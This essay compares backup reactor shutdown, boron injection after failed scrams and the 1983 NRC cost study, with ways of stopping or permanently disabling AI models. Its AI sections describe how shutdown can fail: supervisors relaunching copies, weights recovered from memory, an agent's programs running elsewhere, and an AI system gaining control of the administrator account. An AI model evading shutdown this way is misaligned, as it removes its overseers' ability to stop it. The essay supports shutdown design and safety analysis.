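# Backup shutdown systems and the cost of restarting: should AI systems carry a fallback that permanently disables them?

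## How reactors and AI models are stopped, and what a restart penalty is

A backup shutdown system stops a machine when the usual method has failed. In a boiling water reactor, a nuclear reactor whose core boils water to make steam for the turbine, operators normally stop the reactor by pushing control rods into the core. Their backup is to inject a boron solution, which the plant must remove before the reactor can run again. The time, money and electricity production lost in doing so are the method's restart penalty. A backup with a large restart penalty may make a plant safer, but operators may be reluctant to use it because they know about the penalty.

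AI developers have a more extreme version of the same choice. They can take a model out of service and put it back the next day, or they can destroy it by erasing every copy of its weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model, without which it cannot run) or by wrecking the chips. Should an AI system carry a fallback that nobody can undo, or would an additional recoverable method give the same safety with less loss? Reactor engineers have worked on a milder form of that question for decades, so this section starts with their terms.

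### Stopping a chain reaction and keeping it stopped

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits and releases energy together with two or three new neutrons, any of which may split another nucleus. *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook* (Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan, 2019) describes this chain reaction with a single number, k, the ratio of the neutron population in one generation to that in the previous one. When k is 1, the reactor is critical and its power holds steady. The power rises if k is above 1, and if k is below 1 the reactor is subcritical and the reaction dies away. A generation in an ordinary water-cooled reactor lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second.

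Operators lower k by adding an absorber such as boron, gadolinium or hafnium. These elements readily capture neutrons that could otherwise split uranium, and they release no new ones. Engineers call such a material a neutron poison. Control rods hold it in solid form, and water can carry it in solution. In a scram, or reactor trip, the protection system drives all the rods into the core at once. A successful scram takes seconds, according to the *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text on boiling water reactors. Power drops steeply and then falls more slowly, because a small share of the neutrons emerges late, from the decay of fission fragments. The slowest-decaying group of these fragments has a half-life of about 56 seconds.

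Engineers measure how far a reactor is below critical as reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is zero at k = 1 and negative below it. The shutdown margin is the reactivity by which a reactor is subcritical, or would be if all its rods went in now. The calculation leaves out the strongest rod, which is assumed to have jammed. The US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook *Reactor Operation* (1993) gives one to five percent as the margin that plants typically need, which corresponds to a k between roughly 0.99 and 0.95.

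A reactor that is subcritical just after a scram may not stay subcritical. In a boiling water reactor, k rises again as the fuel cools, steam bubbles collapse into water and certain fission products decay. Keeping the reactor subcritical through these changes is called hold-down, and an absorber that could stop a hot reactor might be too weak to hold down a cold one. The NRC expects the boron system to both stop the reaction and provide hold-down. The boron solution has to outweigh all of these effects combined, with every control rod out and the water down at 70°F (21°C).

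The fission product xenon-135 affects both hold-down and restart because it absorbs neutrons very strongly. It forms from iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.57 hours, and decays with a half-life of 9.1 hours, so it builds up for a while after a shutdown before declining. This xenon helps keep the reactor shut down, but it can also prevent a restart until enough of it has decayed. Bays and colleagues consider this problem more important in reactors with high power density. Most of the xenon is gone within a few days, and something else then has to keep the reactor shut down.

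Absorbers don't affect decay heat, which fission products keep releasing after the chain reaction ends. A reactor that had been running at 1,000 megawatts produces about 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown, according to *Decay Heat*, another DOE handbook text. Bays and colleagues put the figure slightly lower, at up to 6% of the earlier power, and add that the fuel needs cooling for years. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* defines a plant as being in cold shutdown only when its coolant is at atmospheric pressure and below 200°F (93°C). Even after a perfect scram, operators can therefore face an emergency if they lose the means of cooling the core.

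### Why a second layer may add less than it seems

Two pumps are redundant if either can do the job alone. Redundancy protects well against random breakdowns but much less well against common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists design flaws, manufacturing faults, errors in maintenance or operation, and natural events such as floods among the possible causes. It also warns that a backup's failure may stay hidden until a test or an emergency reveals it.

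The usual remedy is diversity, which means having backups that differ in physical principle, manufacturer, design team or the measurement that triggers them, so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. For example, the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* treats boron injection as a backup that is independent of the machinery that drives the control rods. Digital electronics have made the need for diversity more pressing. The IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018) identifies programmable protection systems as ones where common-cause failures could have unacceptable consequences, and describes the separate triggering systems that plants often install as backups.

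Some simple arithmetic, with illustrative figures rather than measurements from any plant, shows how much is at stake. Take two shutdown layers, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together once in 10,000 demands:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause strikes once in 1,000 demands and defeats the pair on its own. The other failures, nine in 1,000 for each layer, remain independent:

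0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

The pair now fails about once in 1,000 demands, ten times as often as before, though neither layer has become any worse.

If a third layer of the same kind is added and the shared cause disables it too, the chance that all three fail is still just over one in 1,000. A much cruder third layer that fails as often as once in ten demands, but for unrelated reasons, lowers that chance to about one in 9,000. Independence from the earlier layers can therefore matter more than reliability in a last line of defence. An AI developer choosing a final fallback faces the same trade-off.

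### What there is to stop in an AI system

Unlike a reactor, which has one core in one building, an AI model may be running in many places at once, and stopping it can mean several things. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or content filters. A company can take a product offline while the model inside it keeps running in other products.

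The most direct way to stop a model is to halt its running copies. To serve many users, an operator loads the same weights onto many servers, and each copy runs separately, so halting one doesn't stop the others. Data centres also commonly use supervising software that relaunches any copy that crashes. If an engineer ends a process without changing the supervisor's settings, the model may be running again within minutes. A reactor engineer would call this a failure of hold-down, meaning that the shutdown worked but did not last.

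The stored weights are files on disks, normally with backups. Deleting them does not stop a copy that is already running, because the chips read the weights from their own memory. Someone with enough access to the server could also write the weights from that memory back to disk. Once the running copies have stopped, deletion prevents a restart, because no file is left from which to start new ones.

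Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as producing text) reach email accounts, code repositories or payment systems. Revoking them stops the agent from using those systems but leaves the model running. Staff can revoke only the credentials they know about, and any program the agent has already started on another machine may keep running.

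The last place to intervene is the computing hardware. Cutting the power to a group of chips halts everything running on them, including unrelated work. Song and colleagues discuss mechanisms built into the chips that could block or halt only particular jobs if they fail an authentication check. They consider the engineering needed to build and integrate such mechanisms the main barrier. Neither method can stop a copy running on someone else's hardware, which is where copies usually run once a developer has published a model's weights.

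Song and colleagues give two reasons why even a cooperative AI system can be hard to shut down. Its parts may be spread over many machines, and some of its tasks cannot simply stop. If a model is driving a car, for example, something else has to take over. Such a task resembles decay heat in that it still needs attention after the shutdown has worked. But physicists can calculate in advance how decay heat will decline, and nobody has a comparable way to predict what an AI agent will leave unfinished.

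### Quick restart, slow restart, no restart

It is useful to sort shutdown methods by what it takes to run the system again.

| Grade | Reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Quick restart | Staff find the cause of the scram and withdraw the rods | Staff load the same weights onto the servers again |
| Slow restart | Staff clear boron from the reactor water before withdrawing the rods | Staff fetch weights from offline storage, or reconnect and test the hardware |
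| No restart | The shutdown has damaged the plant beyond use | No copy of the weights survives, or the chips no longer work |

The first two rows are recoverable stops and the last is permanent disablement. How hard it is to restart depends on the situation as well as the method. Xenon can turn a quick restart into a long wait. Boron is slow to clear partly because demineralisation, a standard way of purifying reactor water, does not remove it effectively, as the NRC notes. The situation matters even more for AI, because the same delete command is a minor nuisance if a backup exists and permanent if none does. "No restart" also applies only to the same model or the same hardware. A developer who still had the training data and code could pay to train a similar model.

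The restart penalty affects safety because it influences when a crew decides to stop. Suppose that a stop costs C and the accident it would prevent costs L. A crew that weighed the two costs evenly would stop as soon as the chance of an accident exceeded C/L. If a stop costs a thousandth as much as the accident, that threshold is 0.1%. If it costs a tenth as much, the threshold is 10%, and gathering enough evidence to reach it might take too long. Real crews may wait even longer, because their employer pays the whole penalty while other people bear much of the cost of an accident.

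This kind of reluctance makes the backup less reliable, just as a broken valve would. In the earlier example, two independent layers each fail once in 100 demands, so both fail together about once in 10,000. If the crew withholds the backup on one in five of the occasions that call for it, the backup fails about 21 times in 100, and the pair fails about once in 480 demands. An automatic trigger would remove the hesitation but introduce spurious actuation, the triggering of a safety system when nothing called for it. Each false alarm would incur the full restart penalty, and if the method is permanent, the first one would disable the system for good.

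### Different means and permanent effects

Diversity and permanence are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse because last-resort methods tend to use unusual means, and unusual means tend to do damage. Boron injection works by a different means from the control rods, and the plant can recover from it. Pulling out a power cable is also a different means from typing a stop command, and a technician can plug the cable back in afterwards. Deleting a model's weights is permanent, but it adds no diversity if staff do it from the same administrator account that they use to stop the model's running copies. A software fault or an intruder that locks staff out of the account would defeat both steps, as would an AI system that had gained control of the account.

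The chance that every backup layer fails depends only on how often each layer fails and how many of its failures it shares with the others, not on whether the last layer can be reversed. If a permanent fallback makes a model less likely to keep running when its operators want it stopped, that is because it stops the model in a different way from the other layers. A reversible method that stops the model in the same way, where one exists, would work as well.

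Permanently disabling a model can add hold-down by removing the chance that someone later restarts it by mistake or under commercial pressure, or that a thief takes the weights from storage and runs them elsewhere. The case for a permanent step therefore depends on how likely such a restart is, and on how much of that risk would remain if the weights were stored offline or if several people had to agree before anyone loaded them.

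## Boiling water reactors: control rods first, boron last

The crew of a boiling water reactor has four ways to stop the chain reaction. They can scram the reactor, trigger the same scram through a separate circuit, drive the control rods in one at a time, or inject boron. Boron injection is the only method that doesn't move the rods, so it would still work after a fault in the machinery they all share. Operators are taught to use it last because it takes minutes, while a scram takes seconds, and because it leaves the reactor hardest to restart.

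### Three ways to move the same rods

Control rods in a boiling water reactor enter from below, so water pressure has to push them in against gravity. *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3* (Lanik, 1981) describes the system at an Alabama plant with 185 rods. Each rod has its own piston and its own tank of water at about 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly 100 times atmospheric pressure. In a scram, one valve lets this water in below the piston. Another lets the water above the piston escape into a set of large, normally empty pipes called the scram discharge volume. The pressure difference drives the rod 90% of the way in within three seconds.

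Compressed air holds both valves shut, but only while a pair of smaller valves for each rod receives electricity. The protection system starts a scram by cutting that electricity. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a power cut or a burst air line also inserts the rods. In case some of the small valves stick, backup valves can empty the air pipe that supplies them all.

Since 1984 the NRC has also required alternate rod injection, a second way to trigger the same rod movement. Under the NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, this equipment must have redundant valves for venting the air. It must also be different from the normal trip system and independent of it, from the sensor's output to the final device, so a plant need not install separate sensors. Once the air has been vented, the same valves and pistons drive the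 rods in as in any other scram, and the water discharges into the same pipes. Alternate rod injection therefore protects against a faulty circuit but not against jammed rods or a full discharge volume.

Operators can also insert rods with the equipment that positions them during normal operation. This equipment sends water to the same pistons through the same narrow pipes as a scram, so it helps mainly when the rods can move but the scram has not moved them far enough. According to the NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, operators are trained to start a scram by hand, then insert rods manually, then cut power to the protection system, and then begin adding boron.

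| Layer | What starts it | What it shares with the normal scram |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scram | The protection system or an operator cuts power to the air valves | – |
| Alternate rod injection | A separate circuit vents the air | Scram valves, pistons, discharge pipes and rods |
| Manual insertion | An operator moves rods with the positioning controls | Pistons, rods and the pipes leading to them |
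| Boron injection | An operator turns a key, or an automatic signal does the same job in some plants | No part of the rod machinery |

### How the boron system works

The NRC's *Standby Liquid Control System* (2011), a chapter of the agency's training manual, describes the equipment using the Shoreham plant on Long Island as its model. A steel tank with a working capacity of 4,850 gallons (about 18,000 litres) holds the boron as dissolved sodium pentaborate. Two electric heaters keep the solution at around 80°F (27°C). Below about 62°F (17°C), a significant amount of the compound can settle out as a solid, which weakens the solution and may clog the pipe to the pumps. For the same reason, staff heat that pipe and the pumps draw from above the bottom of the tank.

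Either of two piston pumps can inject all the boron on its own. Each delivers 41.2 gallons (156 litres) a minute against pressures of up to 1,250 psi, so the crew doesn't have to lower the reactor's pressure first.

Two explosive valves sit between the pumps and the reactor, and only one has to open. Each is sealed by a solid metal plug, because an ordinary valve might leak a little over the years, and even a small leak would put boron into a running reactor. To open the valve, an electric current sets off a small charge, which drives a ram that shears off the plug. A current of about three thousandths of an ampere runs constantly through the firing circuit and keeps a lamp lit in the control room, so the crew can see that the circuit is intact. Firing the charge takes at least two amperes.

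To inject the boron, an operator turns a key switch to one of two positions, one for each pump. This starts that pump, fires both valves and closes off the system that normally cleans the reactor water, because that system might dilute or remove the boron. The crew can confirm that the injection is working by checking that the tank level and reactor power are falling.

The boron solution enters just below the core, and the natural circulation of the water carries it upwards. During a failed scram, operators stop the recirculation pumps and may also lower the water level, because both steps reduce the reactor's power. But a lower water level also weakens the circulation that carries boron into the core, so operators later raise the level again to improve the mixing.

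Rehearsing the full sequence with boron would contaminate the reactor, so staff test the system with pure water. Once in each fuel cycle, while the reactor is shut down, they disarm one explosive valve, fire the other from the control room and pump the water into the vessel. They then replace the fired valve's charge and plug. The test checks the switch, the pump and the valve, but staff rely on calculations for how boron would mix in a hot core.

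The standby system is independent of the control rods, but its pumps and tank heaters use the plant's emergency electricity supply and would stop working if that supply were lost. If the standby system fails for some other reason, the crew can set up the reactor core isolation cooling system, which is driven separately, to inject the boron instead.

### How much boron, and how fast

The boron dose must be large enough to keep a cold reactor shut down with all the control rods out. As the fuel cools, its uranium-238 captures fewer neutrons, which leaves more to split uranium-235. The dose must offset this change, called the Doppler effect, along with others. Designers then add a further shutdown margin.

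They must also assume that the boron will spread through a lot of water. The NRC manual bases the calculation on a high water level in the reactor, open recirculation loops and a running shutdown cooling system, all of which dilute the solution. The NRC's *Standby Liquid Control System (BWR)* (2007), a guide for staff who review plant designs, adds an allowance for leakage and uneven mixing.

Injecting that dose takes up to 10 minutes in the upgraded design. Only one form of boron, boron-10, absorbs neutrons well, and it makes up about a fifth of natural boron. Shoreham's solution contained boron enriched to between 85% and 90% boron-10, which cut the volume needed to about a quarter of the original requirement. Without enrichment, injection at the same pumping rate would take roughly four times as long.

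The enrichment was a response to the 1984 rule, under which a boiling water reactor must be able to control reactivity at least as well as a reference system. The reference system injects 86 gallons (326 litres) a minute of a solution that is 13% sodium pentaborate by weight, made with natural boron, into a vessel 251 inches (6.4 metres) across. According to the NRC guide, the figures come from a General Electric report on plants with vessels of that size. A plant can meet the standard with a faster flow, a stronger solution or more boron-10, and a smaller reactor needs less. The requirement amounts to a product of ratios:

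(Q/86) × (c/13) × (e/20) × (M₀/M) ≥ 1

Here Q is the flow in gallons per minute, c is the percentage of sodium pentaborate in the solution, and e is the percentage of the boron that is boron-10. M is the mass of water the boron has to treat, and M₀ is that mass in the reference plant.

In a reactor of the reference size, one of Shoreham's pumps would reach only 48% of the required rate with a 13% solution of natural boron. With boron enriched to 85%, it would reach about 204% at the same concentration, and a solution of around 6.4% would be enough. According to the NRC manual, many plant owners chose enrichment largely because they could keep their existing pumps.

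Ten minutes may be too long to wait after a failed scram. If the main steam valves close, steam cannot reach the condenser and goes into the suppression pool, a large body of water inside the containment that condenses it. The pool then heats up quickly. The NRC review cites 1983 estimates that operators would have about two minutes to start the boron if they were to keep the pool below 200°F (93°C), or about 17 minutes if the condenser were still taking some of the steam. The 1984 rule nevertheless left the decision to an operator at most existing plants. It required an automatic start only at later plants and at those whose owners had already built one in.

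Newer designs use the same method with different parts. The advanced boiling water reactor has motor-driven valves instead of explosive ones. The later ESBWR (economic simplified boiling water reactor) uses stored pressure instead of pumps, and each of its two injection loops supplies half of the required capacity.

### Kahl: the relays that stuck

The argument for boron is that a single cause could disable most of the control rods. In the 1970s reactor manufacturers considered this too unlikely to design for, although it had already happened at Kahl, a boiling water reactor in Germany. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, dates the failure to 1963. The NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) explains how it happened.

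Staff at Kahl had replaced all the scram relays, the electrical switches that start a scram. In the relays' fail-safe design, a current through each coil held the contacts closed, and cutting the current should have opened them. The manufacturer had not properly heat-cured a protective coating on the new relays. They passed their tests before the reactor restarted, but during the next two weeks the constant current that the fail-safe design required kept the coils warm, and the heat hardened the coating and stuck the contacts together. A routine test then found that all the relays had failed.

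The relay had a long record of good service. The fault apparently began when its manufacturer moved production to another factory, where the curing process changed slightly. Staff at Monticello, a new plant in Minnesota, found the same fault in some of their relays during testing before the reactor went into operation. The NRC staff concluded that a mixture of relay designs, manufacturers or operating modes would most probably have prevented the failure at Kahl.

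Analysts disagreed over whether to count this one event. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, left Kahl out of its statistics because engineers had since corrected the fault. It included some 75,000 scrams on naval reactors and estimated the chance of a scram failure at about three in a million. The NRC staff estimated about 110 in a million. They counted Kahl and excluded the naval record, which was secret and which they thought EPRI had misread.

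The staff replied to EPRI that correcting one fault may do little to improve a system that is already very reliable. Suppose such a system can fail in ten ways, each of which occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of the ten will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years. Correcting it removes only a tenth of the risk, and nobody knows what the other nine are. Operating experience was also too limited to show that a scram fails no more than once in a million demands. With monthly tests, showing this with just 50% confidence would take 58,000 reactor-years without a failure, and commercial reactors of the relevant type had accumulated about 700. This is a strong argument for a backup that works by other means, because its benefit does not depend on anyone identifying the next shared fault in advance.

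### Browns Ferry 3: nowhere for the water to go

On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 were shutting the reactor down for maintenance and had already reduced its power to roughly a third. When they started the scram, the relays worked, but 76 of the 185 control rods stopped short, as the NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980) recorded a few days later. All 76 were on the east side of the core.

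By Lochbaum's account, the crew tried again six minutes later, but 59 rods were still partly out. After another try two minutes later, 47 were. An automatic scram inserted the remaining rods 14 minutes after the first attempt.

Lanik traced the failure to the scram discharge volume. Pistons on the east and west sides emptied into separate sets of pipes, and the east pipes already contained water, which left too little room for the water above the pistons. The best evidence was that the discharged water reached a set of level switches in 19 seconds, compared with 42 to 54 seconds in earlier scrams. Lanik estimated that the east pipes had about 40 gallons of free space, when they should have had around 300. Each pause between scrams let some water drain away, and the next scram pushed the rods in about as far as the newly emptied space allowed.

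The plant had an alarm for this problem, and level switches should have scrammed the reactor before too much water collected. But the switches were in a separate tank on the west side, at the end of about 150 feet of narrow, almost level pipe from the east bank. That tank could drain faster than the pipe filled it, so the east side could fill up while the tank stayed nearly empty. Lanik also found that one blockage in the vent or drain on the west side could fill both sets of pipes and disable every rod. Investigators never established why the water had collected, though Lochbaum reports that most people accept a blockage as the explanation.

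The operators saw that the scram valves on the east side had opened, so alternate rod injection would not have helped. A boron injection would not have depended on the discharge pipes, but the crew finished the shutdown with the rods.

Two months later the NRC described another way for the pipes to fill. The design is fail-safe against a complete loss of control air, which causes a scram, but in a partial loss the outlet valves might open slightly without moving the rods. According to the NRC's *Failure of Control Rods to Insert During a Scram at a BWR* (1980), water leaking past the pistons could then fill the discharge volume within a few minutes.

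### Salem 1: a failure that went unnoticed

Salem 1 in New Jersey is a pressurised water reactor, in which electromagnets hold the rods above the core. Their current passes through two circuit breakers, and opening either one lets the rods fall. On February 25, 1983, with the reactor at 12% power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later (Minogue, 1983, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*), although another NRC account gives 25 seconds.

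In each breaker, an undervoltage trip attachment should have converted the electrical signal into the movement that opened the breaker, but the latches in both attachments had jammed. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance, and Lochbaum adds that the lubricating oil had in effect turned into glue. The breakers could still open, as the manual trip showed. The second breaker had given no protection because staff had maintained both in the same wrong way.

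The same breakers had failed three days earlier. On February 22 an operator tripped the reactor by hand during start-up, which hid the fact that the automatic trip had already failed. Staff restarted the reactor with the fault still in place. According to a later NRC safety evaluation, they discovered the first failure only on February 26, when they looked more closely at the computer's printout of events.

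Low power made the event much less dangerous than it could have been, and the operators were already at the right control panel. The NRC review cites calculations that a Westinghouse reactor such as Salem would exceed a key pressure limit about 100 seconds after a failed trip if the operators did nothing.

Alternate rod injection addresses failures like the one at Kahl, where the circuits failed but nothing was wrong with the rods. Salem's fault was also in the trip equipment, though in a different type of reactor. Of the three failures, the one at Browns Ferry supports having a backup that needs no rods.

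The NRC considers the 1984 rule a success. Its 2003 review found that the protection system had not failed completely at any US plant since the rule, and that automatic scrams had fallen from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 since 1997. Fewer scrams mean fewer chances for a scram to fail, and this change alone made such failures almost ten times rarer. Lochbaum replies that plants were already reducing their scrams for other reasons, and that the repairs ordered directly after Browns Ferry and Salem did more good than the rule. Either way, most of the improvement came from needing the rods less often and maintaining them better. Because no scram has failed completely since the rule, there is also little evidence of how well boron would work if one did.

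### Why boron delays a restart

Injected boron blocks a restart while enough of it stays in the water, because the reactor would remain subcritical even if the operators withdrew every control rod. But the boron is only dissolved in the water and does not damage the fuel or the vessel.

Removing boron is awkward because a boiling water reactor normally has none in its water and has little equipment for dealing with it. According to the NRC manual, Shoreham was designed to keep even small drips out of the plant's water. Drains from the boron equipment lead to a separate tank and then into drums, bypassing the system that treats radioactive waste water. Otherwise, boron could return to the reactor in recycled water and affect its power in ways that nobody had analysed.

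The manual is not entirely consistent about whether the normal clean-up system removes boron. It describes demineralisation as ineffective, but it also explains that the injection switch shuts the system off partly to keep it from removing boron. Both can be true if the system removes some boron but far too little to allow a restart. The crew would then have to replace the water gradually, because the fuel must stay covered.

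If fresh water enters the reactor at the rate that borated water leaves, and the two mix completely, the fraction of boron left after replacing n reactor-volumes of water is e⁻ⁿ. Reaching 1% of the original concentration would take about 4.6 volumes, and 0.1% about 6.9. All the water that comes out contains boron and some radioactivity, so the plant has to store or treat it. The recirculation loops and the shutdown cooling system also need rinsing, because the boron will have spread into them.

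Solid deposits are a smaller problem. The solution in the tank is concentrated enough to leave solids behind when it cools, but the much larger volume of water in the reactor dilutes it. Deposits are therefore more likely in the injection pipes, where undiluted solution may remain after the pumps stop. Staff would have to flush those pipes, refill the tank, and replace the explosive charges and sheared plugs.

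The manual gives no figure for how long this would take. The three failures do not provide one either, because a test revealed the fault at Kahl, and the operators at Browns Ferry and Salem completed their shutdowns with rods.

The delay that boron adds also depends on why the crew injected it. After a real scram failure, the reactor would have to stay shut down anyway while engineers investigated the rods, and staff could clean the water in the meantime. After an accidental injection, there would be nothing else to repair, so the clean-up would account for nearly all the lost time. Boron therefore adds the most delay when the injection was unnecessary, which is why the cost of an accidental injection mattered when the NRC considered automatic triggering.

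### Boron as a routine tool in pressurised water reactors

Operators of pressurised water reactors routinely dissolve boric acid in the coolant to offset the excess reactivity of fresh fuel, then dilute the acid over the months as the fuel burns up. High pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling in bulk. In a boiling water reactor, the steam would leave much of the boron behind, and it would build up in the core.

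A pressurised water reactor has permanent equipment for adding boron, diluting it and storing the borated water. Its operators add boron to keep the reactor shut down when it is cold and remove some of it at each start-up. An extra dose after a failed scram would still delay the restart, but removing it would be routine work on a larger scale. Most of the difficulty of restarting a boiling water reactor after using boron therefore comes from the plant's design.

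Routine use of boron also has a safety drawback. When the coolant in a pressurised water reactor heats up, it expands and slows neutrons less effectively. This normally reduces the power, which helps to limit the damage if a scram fails. But if the water contains a lot of boron, the expansion also pushes some of this absorber out of the core, which partly offsets the drop in power. The offset is largest early in the fuel cycle, when the boron concentration is highest. The NRC review reports that, for reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, the 1983 analysis assumed that for up to half of the cycle the drop in power would be too small to keep the pressure below 3,200 psi.

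High pressure can also keep the boron out of the reactor. If the rods fail to drop and the steam generators run dry, the pressure may rise too high for the injection pumps to overcome, or deform the valves that the borated water has to pass through. The 1984 rule therefore concentrated on limiting the pressure. It required all pressurised water reactors to have separate equipment to stop the turbine and start the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Reactors from Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering also needed a second, diverse scram system to cut the power to the rods.

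## The 1983 US calculation on automatic boron injection

After a failed scram in a boiling water reactor, either an operator or an automatic circuit can start the boron injection. An operator may act too late, but a circuit may inject boron when nothing is wrong, and the plant then loses days of production while staff clean it out. In July 1983 the NRC's staff estimated the cost of both risks. They decided that automatic injection was too expensive to add to existing plants but recommended it for new ones, although an accidental injection would be costly there too.

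### Three competing rules

US regulators had been studying failures to scram since the late 1960s. In 1980 the NRC staff concluded that severe ones might be unacceptably frequent, and in November 1981 the agency asked for comments on three possible rules. The staff's version would have required owners to analyse each reactor against performance criteria. Joseph Hendrie, who proposed his version while he was NRC chairman, wanted a programme to keep scram systems reliable and some specified equipment, including automatic boron injection at boiling water reactors. A group of 22 utilities proposed a fixed list of equipment for each make of reactor. It included a stronger boron system, but only at new plants and under an operator's control.

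Of the first 39 comments, 31 came from utilities. The most common view was that no rule was needed, but that if the NRC insisted on one, it should choose the utilities' version. The agency set up a task force in 1982, and the failure at Salem the following February made the matter more urgent.

Minogue, who headed the NRC's research office, submitted the resulting paper for approval. The staff had adopted the utilities' approach of listing equipment by reactor type, but proposed stricter boron requirements. They wanted the stronger system at every boiling water reactor, old or new, and automatic injection at some.

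### How often each design would fail

The staff first estimated how often a reactor would need a scram, fail to get one and then reach an unacceptable condition. For a boiling water reactor, they defined that condition as a suppression pool hotter than 200°F (93°C). They counted 4.3 disturbances a year requiring a scram, and assumed a scram would fail three times in 100,000. Two-thirds of those failures would be electrical and one-third mechanical.

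In 70% of the disturbances, the condenser would still take some of the steam. The suppression pool would start at 90°F and warm by 3.75°F a minute. The staff set aside 45°F for the heat that would enter the pool when the crew lowered the reactor's pressure, which gave the crew about 17 minutes to reduce the power:

(200 − 45 − 90) / 3.75 ≈ 17

In the other 30%, all the steam would go into the pool, and the crew would have about two minutes even with a stronger boron system. The staff took their error rates from a curve relating human error to the time available. They assumed that crews would fail to act in time in 5% of cases with 17 minutes and 50% of cases with two minutes.

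The utilities' consultant calculated how a delay in starting the boron pumps would affect the pool's temperature in one common design, the BWR/4, if all the steam went to the pool and the crew followed the emergency procedures. With the original pumps, the pool would reach 211°F even if they started at once. With twice the flow, it would peak at 186°F with no delay, 197°F after a two-minute delay and 239°F after a ten-minute delay.

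Minogue reports the staff's results for three successive designs. The starting design included measures that plants had already adopted or would soon adopt, such as repairs to the scram discharge volume and an automatic stop for the recirculation pumps. For this design, the staff calculated 5.3 unacceptable failures per 100,000 reactor-years. Nearly three-quarters of these failures came from the two-minute cases, in which the staff assumed the old boron system was too slow to help.

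The second design added alternate rod injection and a stronger boron system that an operator would start. Alternate rod injection made electrical failures negligible, but mechanical failures remained at one in 100,000 scrams. The two-minute cases contributed about 0.75 failures in 100,000 reactor-years, mostly because crews acted too late. The 17-minute cases contributed another 0.45, because the crew had to get three steps right and each had a 5% chance of error. The total was 1.2 failures in 100,000 reactor-years.

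Automatic injection would lower this to 0.26 in 100,000, or 2.6 in a million. The staff assumed that the automatic system would fail once in 100 demands, and that the crew would still have a 5% chance of failing to restore long-term cooling afterwards:

4.3 × 0.00001 × (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.0000026

Most of the risk that remained therefore still came from human error, though at a step for which the crew would have more time.

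### What automation was worth, and what it cost

To turn these frequencies into money, the staff valued an accident at $10 billion and assumed that a plant would run for 30 years. The benefit of moving from manual to automatic injection was the fall in yearly frequency multiplied by both figures:

(0.000012 − 0.0000026) × $10 billion × 30 ≈ $2.8 million

The $10 billion represented a collective radiation dose of 10 million person-rem to people outside the plant, at $1,000 per person-rem. Leaving out the loss of the reactor itself made the benefit look smaller. The staff also inflated the benefit by assuming that every overheated pool would lead to core damage, even though they thought that slightly exceeding 200°F would probably not break the containment.

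| Change | Failures per 100,000 reactor-years afterwards | Benefit | Cost | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 5.3 | – | – | – |
| Add alternate rod injection and stronger manual boron | 1.2 | $12.3 million | $3.5 million | 3.5 |
| Then automate boron at an existing plant | 0.26 | $2.8 million | $22.5 million | 0.13 |
| Then automate boron at a new plant, or one with the equipment installed | 0.26 | $2.8 million | $5.0 million | 0.56 |

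The stronger manual system was worth far more than it cost. Alternate rod injection accounted for $3.3 million of the $3.5 million cost in the second row, and by itself would have reduced the frequency to about 1.8 in 100,000. Strengthening the manual system by increasing its boron flow cost only $0.2 million and brought a further benefit of about $1.7 million.

Automation at an existing plant was a much worse deal. The staff used the utilities' estimates of what it would cost:

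| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Equipment, engineering and installation | $3.35 million |
| Lost production during installation | $10.0 million |
| One accidental injection in 30 years | $5.0 million |
| Financing, operation and maintenance | $4.2 million |

Lost production cost $500,000 a day, the average price of replacement electricity. The installation figure therefore corresponds to 20 days out of service, and the figure for an accidental injection to 10. An accidental scram caused by the new alternate rod injection equipment was estimated to take two days and cost $1 million, a fifth as much as an accidental boron injection. The staff warned that the cost estimates were very uncertain because much of the total depended on how often the new equipment would trigger by mistake.

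The paper's text does not fully match its tables. The draft rule's text gives the cost of automation as about $24 million and its effect as a sevenfold reduction in risk, whereas the tables imply a reduction of between four and five times. The task force's text gives the benefit as $4.6 million instead of $2.8 million. The differences in risk reduction and benefit probably arise because the text compares automation with alternate rod injection alone. On that comparison, the frequency falls from 1.8 to 0.26 in 100,000, a sevenfold reduction worth $4.6 million. This would also explain why the task force described the ratio for new plants as close to 1, since $4.6 million divided by $5.0 million is 0.92. With either benefit figure, the calculation weighs heavily against automation at existing plants.

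### Where the restart penalty changed the answer

Automatic boron injection at existing plants would have failed the cost-benefit test even if the calculation had left out accidental injection. The cost would have fallen to about $17.5 million, still six times the benefit of $2.8 million. The equipment alone cost more than the benefit.

The penalty mattered much more where the equipment was already in place, because accidental injection was the only cost the staff counted there. The result therefore depended entirely on how often one happened and how long the clean-up took. If a plant could have recovered in two days, as after an accidental scram, the benefit would have been 2.8 times the cost. With a 10-day recovery, automation would have paid for itself only if accidental injections happened less often than about once in 53 years.

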